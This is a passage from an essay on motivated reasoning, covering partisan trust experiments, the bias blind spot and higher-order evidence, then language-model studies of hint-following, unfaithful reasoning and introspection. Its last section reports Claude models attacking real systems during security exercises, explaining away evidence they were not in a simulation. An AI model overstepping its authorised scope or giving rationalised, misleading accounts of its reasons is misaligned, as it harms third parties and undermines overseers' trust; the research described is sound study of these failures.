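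Suppose a woman guesses 50 and the message says that the answer is greater. True News would send this message if the answer is above 50, and Fake News would send it if the answer is below 50. She thinks each case has a probability of 1/2, so the likelihood ratio is 1, and she should trust the message exactly as much as she trusted the source before. The same is true if the message says "less".

Anna's example shows why Thaler's design works. Her trust in the source fell because she was already 90% confident that it was wrong. If her credence in p had been 0.5, an accurate source would have been as likely to deny p as the coin-flipper, so the denial would have told her nothing about which source she had. Thaler's readers always have a credence of 0.5 in the claim they are shown, because the claim is based on their own guess. A Republican may guess 60 and a Democrat 45, but neither has reason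 to find one message more believable than the other.

About 1,000 Americans answered questions on nine political topics, including crime, climate change and gun laws. They could earn more by accurately judging whether the messages came from True News. People who preferred one party judged a message 9 percentage points more likely to be from True News when it favoured that party's view than when it went against it. The effect appeared on eight of the nine topics. On neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, trust fell in between. The estimated gap was about 4 points for people who barely preferred one party, and about 14 for those who gave one party the highest possible rating and the other the lowest. Thaler repeated the experiment a year later with new participants and got the same main results.

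People also trusted Fake News about 6 points more than True News on the political topics, but they did not trust it more on neutral topics. If someone's guess is too high, True News tells them the answer is lower and Fake News tells them it is higher. If they guessed too high because they wanted the number to be high, Fake News is telling them what they want to hear.

Thaler tested several other explanations. Some people might have misunderstood what a median is and given a guess that was not in the middle of their beliefs, but the results were similar for those whose stated range was symmetrical around their guess. Others might have wanted to make a political statement, but they could already have done that with their first guess. Among those who could guess again, people still followed messages that favoured their party more often than messages that didn't.

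He could not completely rule out that people guessed hastily, thought again when the message appeared, and then remembered more that supported their side. In that case, their first guess was not their true median. They spent almost the same time on welcome messages (14.6 seconds) as on unwelcome ones (14.8 seconds), so they don't seem to have thought longer about one kind, but they could still have thought about different things.

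Thaler describes a motive as working like an extra piece of evidence. By his estimates, people judge a welcome message as if they had extra evidence for it with a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, and they penalise an unwelcome one by a similar amount. The effect is small for a single message, but someone who judged ten welcome reports from the same newspaper this way, and combined the boosts, would go from even odds that the newspaper was reliable to about 6 to 1 without having learned anything about it.

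### Giving people a side at random

Another way to remove differences in prior beliefs is to give people a new loyalty. The Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?* describes an experiment that Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski published in 2026. More than 600 Americans took a fake personality test that supposedly matched them with Team Spain, Team Greece or no team, but the experimenters assigned them at random. The participants then judged whether statements were true, for example that Spain has produced more Nobel Prize winners than Greece.

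Chance decided whether people joined Team Spain or Team Greece, so members of Team Spain can't have known more about Spain on average than members of Team Greece. Yet people were readier to accept statements that favoured their own team and to reject those that favoured the other. This is good evidence that having a side affects which statements people accept, apart from what they know.

It is weaker evidence about credences. The researchers measured how well people could tell true statements from false ones separately from how readily they called any statement true, and the shift was in this readiness, or threshold. Someone can lower their threshold without becoming more confident, as when the chocolate lover keeps eating chocolate that she thinks is probably causing her headaches. A member of Team Spain who was 45% confident of a flattering statement might have called it true out of loyalty.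 Thaler's participants gave probabilities and could earn money for accurate ones, so his result is harder to explain this way.

### Whether people reject facts to feel better

*New research challenges a major theory about political bias* (Petrova, 2026) reports three studies by Filip Kiil of more than 4,100 Danish voters. The studies tested whether people reject unwelcome facts because the facts upset them, which is one way motives could affect political beliefs. In the first study, voters judged politicians' factual claims about immigration. They were about 31 percentage points more likely to believe a claim that supported their views than one that challenged them. Voters who said they usually accepted unpleasant feelings rather than trying to escape them were no more likely to believe unwelcome facts.

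In the second study, every claim was true and came from the national statistics office. Half of the voters first listened to a recording that guided them through accepting unpleasant sensations. The recording made them more accepting for the moment, but no more likely to believe facts that contradicted their position. In the third study, people who habitually coped with stress by rethinking the situation were slightly more willing to believe unwelcome facts. The theory predicted the opposite, since such people should be good at explaining bad news away.

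These results count against the idea that partisans reject facts to calm themselves, at least about immigration in Denmark, but they don't count against every motive. A voter might want to stay loyal to a party without feeling distress, or a fact might trigger dislike too quickly for a breathing exercise to help. A sceptic would also expect these results, because if voters reject claims only because of their prior beliefs, making them calmer should change nothing. The 31-point gap doesn't help decide between these explanations, since people who disagree about immigration will naturally believe different claims about it.

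### How much of the bias is motivated

The best estimates come from experiments that randomly assigned what people had reason to want, or in which prior beliefs should have made no difference. Thaler found a gap of 9 points. The experiments on threatening patterns, interviews with employers and debating competitions also ruled out prior beliefs as an explanation, and found effects of roughly 4 to 8 points. These figures measure different things, but they suggest that motives typically shift a judgment by several percentage points and seldom reverse it.

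The effect is small enough that prior beliefs could still explain much of the gap between real partisans, as the sceptics argue. Prior beliefs alone gave Anna a gap of 25 points. But experimenters can assign only mild motives. Participants have no long-standing attachment to Team Spain, and a wrong guess about the murder rate barely hurts their self-respect. Someone in Don's position cares far more about the answer and has weeks to work on it.

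Prior beliefs also justify judging new evidence differently only if people formed those beliefs without bias. Hutmacher and colleagues point out that judging new evidence by an existing world view may be rational if that view rests on sound experience, but that people partly choose which sources to trust in forming it. Suppose Anna began at 0.6 and read ten reports on each side, which together should have left her belief unchanged. If she gave every welcome report a likelihood ratio 1.2 times too high, she would now be at about 0.9. Her response to the next report could follow Bayes' rule exactly, and an experimenter who measured her prior and allowed for it would find no bias.

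## Why one's own biased reasoning is hard to notice

People who check only their latest inference for bias can miss the bias in their earlier choices about what to read and whom to trust.

### Evidence that arrives already sorted

Suppose there are ten pieces of evidence about whether the candidate Betty works for is sexist. Five suggest that he is not and five suggest that he is, each with a likelihood ratio of 2. Someone who started at even odds and saw all ten should still be at even odds. Betty finds all five favourable items but only two of the unfavourable ones. Her odds go to 2⁵ / 2² = 8 to 1, so she is 89% confident that he is not sexist when the full evidence supports 50%.

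She could recheck her seven steps as often as she liked without finding a mistake, because each one follows Bayes' rule. But her evidence was filtered, meaning that whether an item reached her depended on which side it supported. She could not tell this from the items themselves. If someone had drawn seven of the ten at random, the same five and two would have come up about one time in twelve, and odds of 8 to 1 would then have been the right response.

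Betty doesn't account for the evidence she didn't find. If she knew that there were ten items and that she would have come across every favourable one, she could infer that the missing three were unfavourable and return to even odds. She could also correct for the filter without knowing the total if she knew how strong the filter was. Suppose each item has a 2/3 chance of favouring the candidate if he is not sexist and a 1/3 chance if he is. If favourable items always reach her and unfavourable ones reach her 40% of the time, each favourable item she sees should multiply the odds in his favour by only 1.5, and each unfavourable one should divide them by 2.67. Her seven items then give odds of about 1.07 to 1. Few people can make this correction, because few know how strong their own filter is.

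Motivated reasoning can also affect what people count as evidence. Jettinghoff (2025) found in *Believe What You Will* that people were more willing to call an anecdote or a non-expert's opinion "evidence" when it supported what they preferred to believe. Someone who did this could carefully count the evidence on each side and still get a count biased toward their preferred belief.

Yudkowsky describes an extreme case in his essay "The Bottom Line". One of two sealed boxes contains a diamond, and the owner of box B hires a clever arguer to sell it. The arguer first writes at the bottom of a page that box B contains the diamond, then fills the space above with arguments. He would have written the same last line if the diamond had been in box A, so his conclusion has a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning it is no evidence of where the diamond is. Yudkowsky thinks the same is true when a person's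 wish settles their conclusion before they start thinking of reasons, and that no reasons they add afterwards can make the conclusion more likely to be right.

This is compatible with Kelly's point that a flaw is real whatever one's motive for looking for it. A buyer may learn something true from each sign the arguer lists, but should also ask which signs an honest investigator would have listed. Someone who is both the arguer and the buyer may not think to ask that.

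### Stopping when the answer is welcome

Yudkowsky uses the term "motivated stopping" for ending a search because it has reached a conclusion one likes. This need not produce a false belief if the person updates correctly on everything they have seen. Suppose Betty reads items in random order, from a very large supply, and stops as soon as the favourable ones lead by two. Her odds that the candidate is not sexist are then 4 to 1. Those odds are correct, although she has given up the chance to learn more, because she is certain to reach this point eventually if he is not sexist and has a 1/4 chance of ever reaching it if he is.

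Choosing when to stop checking does more harm when it also determines which results a person keeps. Suppose a man wants to know whether he can afford a house. He starts out thinking yes and no are equally likely, and each calculation he does has an 80% chance of being right. He stops if the first answer is yes, but if it is no, he suspects a mistake, recalculates and uses the second answer.

If he can afford the house, he will end up with a yes 96% of the time, and if he can't, 36% of the time. A final yes therefore justifies 73% confidence on average, compared with 80% for a single calculation. If the yes came on the second attempt, the two answers cancel out and he should be only 50% confident. He did each calculation honestly, and rechecking is normally good practice. But he threw away the first answer and never rechecked a yes, and checking the calculation he kept would reveal neither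 mistake.

### How little it means to feel objective

People who can't find a biased step may still rely on a general sense that they have been fair. How much this sense is worth depends on how often biased people have it too. Suppose 90% of biased reasoners and 95% of unbiased ones feel objective. If a woman thinks there is a 40% chance that she is biased on some question, and then notices that she feels objective, the arithmetic is

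odds of bias = 40/60 × 0.90/0.95 = 0.63

Her suspicion should fall from 40% to about 39%. For it to fall to 10%, feeling objective would have to be six times as common among unbiased people as among biased ones. If she did not feel objective, her suspicion should instead rise to 57%. That would be more informative, but with these numbers it would happen only 7% of the time.

Biased people seem to feel objective very often. In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross describe a follow-up study of people who had rated themselves better than average. These people insisted their ratings were accurate, even after reading about the bias that could have inflated them.

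### Plausible reasons in place of causes

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often can't observe what caused their own judgments. In one demonstration, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned the pair's position when explaining their choice, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people work out a sensible reason for their choice and report that. As evidence, they pointed out that outsiders who only read a description of such experiments tend to give the same explanations as the participants.

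People don't always get their reasons wrong. Jettinghoff cites work by Morris and colleagues in which people accurately reported how much preferences such as frugality had influenced their decisions. A shopper who chooses the cheapest pair can easily notice the price and remember caring about it. Don's hope is more like the position of the stockings. It was never a premise in his argument. It made the referees' comments seem weaker than they were, so if he goes over the argument he will find only that the referees misunderstood him, which is a perfectly respectable reason. (Language models can also write out respectable reasons that omit what influenced their answers.)

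The psychologist Emily Pronin argues that people put too much trust in looking inward, a tendency she calls the introspection illusion. On her account, people check themselves for bias by searching their thoughts for biased motives, and when they find none, they conclude that they are fair. They can't search other people's thoughts, so they judge others by how people generally behave.

### The bias blind spot

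If Pronin is right, people should think themselves less biased than others. She and her colleagues reported this tendency in 2002 and named it the bias blind spot. In three surveys, people read descriptions of biases and rated themselves as less subject to them than the average American, their classmates in a seminar or fellow travellers at an airport.

Other researchers have replicated the result many times. *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2022) reports that a team led by Chandrashekar replicated effects from the original studies in a series of preregistered experiments published in 2021. Forensic experts also see bias as much less of a problem in their own work than in their colleagues' work.

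Mandel and colleagues ran two experiments with 1,057 Canadians and Americans. In the first, 653 people each read about seven of 14 biases, such as the tendency to take credit for success and blame circumstances for failure. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their own bias at 4.20 on average and the average respondent's at 4.73. The gap appeared for all 14 biases. In the second, 404 people rated themselves and others in separate parts of the session, which was meant to make direct comparison less likely. The averages were 4.36 for themselves and 4.84 for others.

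If everyone had answered accurately, the two averages would have been equal. The gap therefore means that people made mistakes on average, but it doesn't show who made them, so someone who claims to be less biased than most may be right.

Being good at reasoning does not seem to help people notice their own biases. In 2012 Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich studied the bias blind spot, which is the tendency to see oneself as less biased than other people. They used biases from research on judgment, such as relying too heavily on the first number one hears. People who scored higher on measures of cognitive ability and reflective thinking had slightly larger blind spots, but the size of people's blind spots was generally unrelated to how biased they were on the tasks themselves.

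A later study by Scopelliti and colleagues did not find that more able people had larger blind spots, but both teams relied on self-reported test scores. Mandel and colleagues gave people a short ability test and found a correlation of 0.20 between ability and blind spot size in each experiment. In the second experiment, more able people were less susceptible to three of the six biases, but this did not explain their larger blind spots. A correlation of 0.20 accounts for only about 4% of the differences between people, so ability hardly makes the blind spot worse, but there is no sign that it protects against the blind spot either.

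The evidence about what causes the blind spot is weaker. In a 2007 study by Pronin and Matthew Kugler, people said they relied more on introspection when judging themselves and more on how people generally behave when judging others. When Mandel and colleagues asked the same questions in their second experiment, participants said they relied mostly on general behaviour in both cases, though somewhat less when judging themselves. How far they favoured introspection for themselves explained only about 1% of the variation in their blind spots. But if Nisbett and Wilson were right, people's reports of how they reached a judgment are poor evidence for or against introspection as the cause.

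Mandel and colleagues suspect that the blind spot largely results from how researchers ask about it. The description of a bias given to participants usually begins by saying that psychologists have found it in people generally. Participants who then rate the average person above the midpoint of the scale are repeating what they were just told, but they have been told nothing about themselves in particular. In the first experiment, 74% of participants rated others above the midpoint on average, and 50% rated themselves above it. Ratings of oneself also varied more than ratings of others, as this explanation predicts. In one of the original studies, people thought their own parents were about as unbiased as themselves, perhaps because they knew too much about their parents to rely on a generalisation.

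This may explain part of the gap, but not why people think the generalisation doesn't apply to them. Someone who hears that most people have a bias, and has no special evidence about their own case, should expect to have it too. People's ratings of themselves would also vary more if they simply knew, or thought they knew, more about themselves. A more direct test would have been to change the wording and see whether the gap shrank, but Mandel and colleagues did not do this.

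### Doubting one's own reasoning

Suppose Don learns all this and begins to suspect that his own reasoning is biased. He now has higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how reliable his reasoning is rather than about the article. Philosophers disagree about what he should do with it.

A standard example, from the philosopher Adam Elga, is a pilot who calculates that she has enough fuel to reach a distant airport. She then learns that she has been flying at a height where thin air may have impaired her thinking without her feeling any different. Suppose her calculations are right 95% of the time when she is unimpaired and 50% of the time when she is impaired, and there is a 60% chance that she is impaired. Her answer then has a 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 68% chance of being right. If she has no other reason to expect enough fuel or too little, Elga and David Christensen would say that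 she should be about 68% confident, even if her calculation was perfect.

Christensen adds that she must set the calculation aside while she decides how far to trust it. Otherwise she could argue that there is enough fuel, that she correctly concluded there was, and that she was therefore thinking clearly. A self-deceiver could use the same argument. Don, for example, could reason that the referees did misunderstand him, so his hope can't have misled him.

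Other philosophers, including Maria Lasonen-Aarnio and Brian Weatherson, disagree. The altitude has no bearing on how much fuel is in the tank. If the gauge readings showed there was enough, they still do, so a pilot who reasoned correctly from them would be ignoring excellent evidence if she lost confidence. They can also ask where her doubt should end, since she has to use the same possibly impaired mind to judge how badly altitude impairs people.

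The usual reply is that a pilot who had miscalculated could say all of this just as confidently. A pilot who stays confident also seems committed to thinking "there is enough fuel, but my reasons for thinking so are probably no good", which sounds irrational. Some opponents accept that it could be rational to think something like this.

Miriam Schoenfield has suggested that the two sides recommend different things. Following the evidence perfectly is the best procedure for anyone who manages it, but allowing for one's own unreliability is the better plan for someone who can only try. Don needs the second kind of advice. Telling him to judge the comments on their merits won't help, because he was already trying to do that.

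But even if Don accepts Christensen's advice, he can't easily apply it. The pilot knows roughly what impairment does, which is to make her answers no better than guesses. Don has to know how far, and in which direction, a bias would have moved him. He is 58% confident that his article is sound. Suppose he thinks there is a 40% chance that hope has distorted his odds, and that this suspicion has nothing to do with whether the article is good. His corrected credence is then 0.6 × 0.58 plus 0.4 times whatever his credence would be without the distortion:

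| What he thinks the distortion would be | Corrected credence that the article is sound |
|---|---|
| His odds are 8 times too high | 0.41 |
| His odds are 2 times too high | 0.51 |
| His odds are 8 times too high or 8 times too low, with equal probability | 0.56 |

With the payoffs used earlier, he should revise the article if his credence is below 0.5 and send it unchanged if it is above. His decision therefore depends on how large he assumes his bias is, and if he has no idea of its direction, suspecting it makes almost no difference. He can't infer the direction just from knowing what he wants, since people like the jealous husband err against their own wishes.

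Don also has to estimate the 40% himself. If he wants the article to be sound, he has a reason to want his judgment of it to have been fair, and the bias blind spot suggests that his estimate will be too low. If he put the chance of distortion at 5%, allowing for an eightfold error would move him only from 0.58 to 0.56. He could reread the referees' comments, but with the same hope he would probably reach the same verdict, which would be no better evidence of fairness than his feeling of objectivity was. An outside figure, such as how often hopeful authors turn out to be right, would not have this problem.

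### People who know they are biased and approve

All these obstacles concern people who would object to their bias if they saw it. In *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning*, Cusimano and Lombrozo (2023) argue that people with a moral motive often do see their bias and think it is justified. Cusimano and Lombrozo count a belief as biased if considerations unrelated to its accuracy affected it, and they take no position on whether such bias is always wrong.

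Their first study had two versions, with 122 and 225 Americans. Participants considered claims such as "God exists", "people have free will" and "black holes exist". For each claim, they said whether they believed it, what their evidence supported, and whether believing it would make them a better or more helpful person. In the first version, they judged their evidence by imagining they had shared all of it with a perfectly open-minded and logical listener, then estimating the probability the listener would give the claim.

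In research by Cusimano and Lombrozo, people believed 90% of the claims they thought their evidence favoured and 17% of the claims they thought it did not. But among the fifth of claims they rated most morally valuable, they believed 43% of those they thought their evidence did not favour, and they generally felt justified in doing so. Expecting a belief to make life easier or make them more popular had no such effect once the researchers accounted for the belief's moral value.

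The 43% includes claims for which people thought their evidence was evenly balanced, which makes it less startling. As Cusimano and Lombrozo point out, the study also can't show that people were right about their own reasoning. In their other studies, they therefore tried to produce a moral bias and then asked people whether they had noticed it.

In the second study, 1,070 people read about one of two real studies of tipping in Houston restaurants. The two had similar methods, but one found that ethnic minorities left smaller tips and the other found no difference. Some participants read only the methods and aims, and others also read the results. Those who read that a study had found a racial difference rated its quality at 3.49 out of 7, compared with 3.84 among those who read only its methods and aims. The other study's rating was about the same whether or not participants read its results.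 Prior beliefs don't explain the lower rating, because people in a pilot survey had on average guessed that Black customers tipped less.

Participants then rated how much their evaluation had been affected by their view of whether it is disrespectful to judge someone's tipping by race. Those who had marked down the unwelcome result reported the most influence, 4.24 out of 7, compared with 3.4 to 3.6 in the other groups. Across all groups, 74% thought the influence had been about right.

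The third study tested the blind spot directly. In it, 700 people read one of the two sets of results, said whether they believed it, and rated how much they and the other participants had been biased. Only 53% accepted the finding of a racial difference, compared with 70% for the finding of no difference. Overall, people rated others as more biased than themselves, as usual. But those who rejected the racial difference thought concern about respect had affected them and others equally, with both average ratings between 4.5 and 4.6. Among those who accepted it, the average ratings were 4.70 for others and 3.60 for themselves. The gap between ratings of others and of oneself remained larger for wishful thinking than for concern about respect.

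In the fourth study, 800 people read about research on drugs that delay puberty in teenagers with gender dysphoria. Half read that the teenagers' psychological functioning had improved over two years, and half read that their gender dysphoria had not. Some participants worried more about wrongly concluding that such treatment helps, and others about wrongly ruling it out. They were slower to accept a result if accepting it risked the mistake they worried about more, even after Cusimano and Lombrozo accounted for participants' prior guesses. Participants also tended to say that this worry had influenced them. Over three-quarters said they had given each concern the right weight.

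These results are good evidence that people will admit to a moral motive, but weaker evidence that they can notice it affecting their judgment. In the second study, groups whose ratings showed no moral bias still reported that moral concerns had moderately influenced them, so people don't reliably tell when that influence is absent. Those who had just rated an offensive finding low could also have inferred their motive from the situation, as an outsider would. Their reports would then be plausible explanations of the kind Nisbett and Wilson described, though correct in this case.

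The third study's finding that the blind spot disappeared is also an average. Since 30% of people also rejected the inoffensive finding, perhaps only about a third of those who rejected the offensive one did so because it was offensive. The averages don't show whether those were the people who admitted to being biased.

The fourth study does not establish whether people approved of a biased credence. Participants could say that they believed the result, believed the opposite or were withholding belief. As with Team Spain, the motive may have changed only how confident they had to be before accepting the claim, and they could approve of that change without approving of self-deception.

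### Whether motivated reasoning needs self-deception

Jettinghoff argues that motivated reasoning may often need no self-deception. Psychologists have traditionally assumed that everyone thinks factual beliefs should rest on evidence alone, so people who reason towards what they want to believe must hide this from themselves. He asked people what they thought factual beliefs should depend on and repeatedly found three groups. "Empiricists" mostly approved only of accuracy, "moralists" also approved of moral considerations, and "indiscriminates" approved of emotional and social considerations as well. In a sample of 1,249 Americans matched to the population on sex, education and party, 20% were empiricists, 49% were moralists and 31% were indiscriminates.

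In two further experiments, with about 1,260 people each, participants rated how useful either analytic or emotional intelligence was and then took a test of it. Jettinghoff randomly told each person that they had scored either 20 percentiles above or 20 percentiles below what they expected, and then had them rate the skill again. On average, people rated the skill as more useful after good news than after bad, but the effect was clear only among the indiscriminates, who had no objection to reasoning in a self-serving way. Jettinghoff concludes that they had nothing to hide from themselves.

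This doesn't follow, because approving of emotional reasoning in general is different from noticing that one has just done it. Jettinghoff did not ask participants whether the feedback had affected their second rating. He also asked for their views about belief after giving them the feedback, so the feedback could have influenced their answers. The difference between indiscriminates and moralists was not quite statistically significant in the second experiment.

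His last two experiments support the older view. When the motive was moral, even the empiricists were more willing to count an anecdote as evidence if it suited them. They had said they disapproved of such reasoning, so they may well not have noticed themselves doing it.

Cusimano and Lombrozo are more cautious, saying that people are sometimes aware of their biases and sometimes not. The two researchers say they chose moral motives because people were most likely to be aware of those. People still have a blind spot for biases that come from motives they find harder to defend, such as vanity, comfort or hope.

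Noticing a bias may not be enough to correct it. Two people who disagree because they fear different mistakes may both know that this is why they disagree and see no reason to change. On Holton's view they are not self-deceived, since they are right about why they believe what they do. They can still be wrong about the subject itself, such as tipping or medicine, and knowing why they hold their beliefs does not correct that error.

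## Rationalised answers in language models

Researchers can ask a language model the same question with and without some influence, but they can't rerun a person's reasoning without the hope or fear that may have biased it. If they set the model to choose the most probable next word every time, any difference between its two answers should come from the difference in the prompts. They can also read the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text.

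### Answers that follow a hint

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, used both methods on three fairly small open models: Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B. They took multiple-choice questions from four sets, covering general knowledge (MMLU), algebra (AQuA), science (ARC-Challenge) and common sense (CommonsenseQA). Each model answered every question without a hint, and then with hints pointing to each option in turn. There were three kinds of hint: a statement that an expert favoured the option, text that made it look as if the model had already given that answer, and a formatting tag that marked the option as correct. Before each answer, the model wrote out its reasoning, called a chain of thought.

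Mirtaheri and Belkin labelled an answer "motivated" if the model switched to the hinted option, "aligned" if it had also chosen that option without the hint, and "resistant" if it kept its original answer despite the hint. The models seldom switched to an option that the hint had not suggested, so most switches were probably not random.

Motivated answers were most common when the hint looked like the model's own earlier answer. Models followed hints more often on common-sense questions than on algebra. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that hints also changed the answers of 12 reasoning models between 20% and 45% of the time, depending on the model.

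Mirtaheri and Belkin then trained classifiers, called probes, to recognise motivated answers from the activations alone. For the expert and tag hints, they left out responses whose reasoning mentioned the hint. They evaluated the probes by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen motivated answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen answer of another kind. Guessing would give an AUC of 50%.

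Probes applied before the models had written any reasoning scored 65% to 82% at predicting which answers would be motivated. They did about as well as GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model that read the full reasoning and the final answer, at the narrower task of telling motivated answers from aligned ones. Probes applied after the reasoning did better than GPT-5-nano, though by a smaller margin for Llama.

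Another set of probes predicted which option the hint had pointed to. At the end of the reasoning, they were right more than 86% of the time for Qwen and Gemma, and accuracy was high even when the model had not followed the hint. In one example, Qwen answered general-knowledge questions after an expert's hint. The probe's accuracy was 99% at the start of the reasoning, when the model had just read the hint. It fell in the middle almost to the 25% expected by chance, then rose to 95% near the end. The rise suggests that the model used the hint again as it approached its answer, without mentioning it.

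### Whether a model can report its reasons

A probe can predict a motivated answer without detecting the reason for it. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 four-option questions right without a hint, and follows right and wrong hints equally often. Then 80% of its aligned answers will be correct, but only about 7% of its motivated ones. A probe that detected only whether an answer was correct would therefore distinguish the two kinds with an AUC of 87%. Mirtaheri and Belkin say they do not yet know which features their probes rely on.

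They also did not ask the models whether the hint had influenced them. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that when an explanation omits a known cause, the process that wrote it may never have drawn on that cause, or may have drawn on it without naming it. The text looks the same in both cases.

In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) had three models make lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and inserted into the model's reasoning text a reason for leaving out an obvious choice. The models normally included that choice more than 99% of the time, but did so only 7% to 44% of the time with the planted reason. When asked why the choice was missing, they gave the planted reason in 14% to 71% of cases if it was plausible, and in 1% to 18% if the planted reason was hatred of humans. Otherwise they tended to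 offer unrelated reasons, such as wanting to represent a range of fields.

These explanations resemble those of the shoppers who never mentioned the position of the stockings, though the shoppers probably couldn't tell that it had affected them. One of the three models, Qwen3-235B, gave the plausible reason 71% of the time and the hateful one only 18%, so an inability to identify the cause can't explain all its omissions.

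More capable models have a similar problem. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, found that most of eleven frontier models rarely disclosed it when information supplied with a question had influenced their answer. The rest attributed their answers to information that had made no difference. Training four open models on comparisons between answers given with and without the information helped them distinguish answers that a user's suggestion had changed from those they would have given anyway.

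A fluent confession does not show that a model has noticed its bias. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models tried to infer an author's age from their writing and then explained their mistakes. DeepSeek V4 was the most self-critical and referred to stereotypes in 68 of its 114 explanations. It also had the lowest accuracy and the highest stated confidence.

### Asking models about planted states

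A stricter test is to change a model's activations directly and ask whether it notices. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) added activation patterns associated with particular concepts, such as text in capital letters. Under the best conditions, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models he tested, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, before they had written anything from which they could have inferred it.

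But the models may have detected only that something was unusual. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added a condition in which the prompt told open models that they were obsessed with a concept, but their activations were left unchanged. The models that had seemed able to detect changes to their activations often reported such a change in this condition too. Even when they could choose "the prompt was manipulated" as an answer, they could not reliably distinguish a manipulated prompt from changed activations.

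Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, found that eight open models did no better than chance when asked whether their computation had changed. Probes on two of them detected the changes with 75% and 95.8% accuracy. In a later study, *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), he added a pattern associated with pain to Qwen2.5-32B. The model then chose to delete a user's photographs rather than turn on a desk lamp in at least 80% of trials, compared with at most 29% under a pattern for sadness, but it never named pain in 2,880 trials. Probes distinguished pain from sadness almost perfectly, and after training, two smaller models reported the planted state without error.

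An internal state can change what a model does and be easy for researchers to read, even if the model doesn't report it. The success of Mirtaheri and Belkin's probes therefore doesn't show that their models could have explained why they switched. Ferrara's results with trained models suggest that such models might learn to explain this.

Success at such a test may not mean much either. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered the activations for one of nine sentences and asked a 32-billion-parameter model which sentence they had changed. It was right 89.6% of the time when the change was at the first layer, but 37.7% when it was six layers later. Even in an untrained network, a probe could locate a first-layer change 37% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. The trained model may have been using a similarly simple trace, which would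 not help it explain why it gave an answer.

### Models that explained away evidence

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to it. In July the company had said the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In the September assessment it withdrew this explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said.

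One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were a simulation. Anthropic later showed separate copies of the model each result it had received during the incident, one at a time and without the context. The copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system, while Mythos 5 had clearly read about 1% of them that way during the incident. An internal research model had spent a long time testing whether the internet was real. Its copies judged that 66% of the evidence from that period pointed to a real system, while the model had read 31% that way in its original reasoning.

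These comparisons exaggerate the bias somewhat. Anthropic asked the copies directly whether each result looked real, while Mythos 5 often didn't raise the question. The prompt had also given Mythos 5 a good reason to expect a simulation. Suppose that reason justified odds of 100 to 1 in favour of a simulation. Seven independent results, each twice as probable on the real internet as in a simulation, would bring the odds to 100 to 128, so the model should have thought the internet was probably real. The results were not fully independent, because one very good replica could have produced them all. But Mythos 5 took more than 1,800 actions and never systematically tested whether it was in a replica.

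Anthropic also reran Mythos 5 from just before it committed to its plan, with clearer evidence that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of reruns, much as before. Perhaps it had never believed that it was in a simulation, or it would have done the same whatever it believed. Its reasoning sometimes supports the second explanation, noting that its next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated. When a message stated outright that the host was on the public internet, it always abandoned its original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated alternative.

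There is only weak evidence that a language model giving a rationalised answer also holds a hidden true belief. Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's activations into ordinary language. In 44 of the 234 steps where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, the tool's output indicated that the environment was real. But the tool's output can be fabricated, and Anthropic does not treat the result as decisive.

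The research model admitted bias more readily. When a questioner told it that it had explained away signs that the internet was real and asked whether this was biased, it at least partly agreed every time. But the questioner had already described the mistake, so the model may have recognised it only then, or may have just gone along with the questioner.

Anthropic found no single cause of the biased reasoning. Its newest models showed less of it, as did a version of Mythos 5 trained on more tasks designed to teach appropriate boundaries.

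### Whether "motive" is the right word

If the deflationary account is right, a trained tendency to finish a task could bias a model's reasoning as hope biased Don's. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, found that when training rewards a model for conduct that violates principles it is later told to follow, the model can produce reasoning that justifies the conduct. In Anthropic's reruns, the research model also behaved as if the task were driving it. When the instructions let it give up without penalty if its environment failed, it always gave up within four turns of discovering that its assigned target was gone.

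The word fits Mirtaheri and Belkin's results less well, because their label requires only that the answer switched to the hint. Such a switch can be reasonable, since an expert's opinion is evidence. Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 30% and B 40%, and then hears that an expert who is right 80% of the time chose A. If the expert's mistakes are spread evenly over the other three options, the expert is 12 times as likely to choose A when A is right as when B is right. The model should then switch to A on grounds of accuracy alone. It may still mislead readers if its reasoning never mentions the expert.

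The Claude incidents also have explanations that involve no motive. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, so the models may have learned to assume they are in one. They may also tend to continue whatever they have been doing. A reminder of the exercise's limits stopped Mythos 5 immediately in 90% of reruns when it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

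Pate, He and colleagues (2026) tried to give language models human motives, with little success. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, they repeated four political studies, which had involved 8,558 people, on ten models. In one of the studies, people who expected to have to justify their party affiliation moved closer to their party's position on an energy law. The researchers correlated the models' average responses across conditions with people's. In 18 of the 40 comparisons, the model did not answer often enough to give a result. Only three of the other 22 correlations were statistically significant, and the highest was 0.53 on a scale from −1 to 1.

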